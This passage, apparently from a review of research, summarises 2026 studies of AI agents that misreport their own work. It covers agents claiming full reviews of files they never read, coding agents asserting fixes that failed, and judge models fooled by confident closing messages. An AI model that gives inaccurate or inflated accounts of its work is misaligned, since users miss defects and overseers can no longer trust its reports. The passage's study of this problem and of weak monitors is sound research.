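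Newer models make similar errors. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on five reviewing tasks, such as checking a program for security problems or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Each task's files all fitted in every model's context at once, and nothing prevented the agents from reading them. The researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

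The experimenters counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left some files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, either because it claimed a full review (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the unread files (27.5%). The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% to 96% across models. A language model classified the reports, but the experimenters used the record of each agent's actions to determine which files it had read.

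The false claims also hid defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted some in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

These tasks were artificial, but the problem also occurs in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from a random sample of real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success.

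In one session, the agent said its change ensured that the database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors as before. The agent then discovered that its code was throwing away every database command because each one began with a comment. It had changed the code, but it was wrong about the result, and only the user's check revealed this.

A second model that reads the record of a run may miss such errors. Advani also studied 9,876 customer-service runs and used five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The judges never achieved an AUROC above 0.65 under various instructions, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple program trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges were separate from the agents, but they couldn't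 look up the state of the customer's account.

The agents made far fewer false claims of success when someone else could check the result. The agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. In telephone-support tasks, where a simulated customer could test whether the service worked, it claimed success in 3% of failures and admitted in 79% that it hadn't solved the problem. The tasks differed in other ways, and Advani says that more environments of this kind would be needed to show that the customer's checks made the difference.
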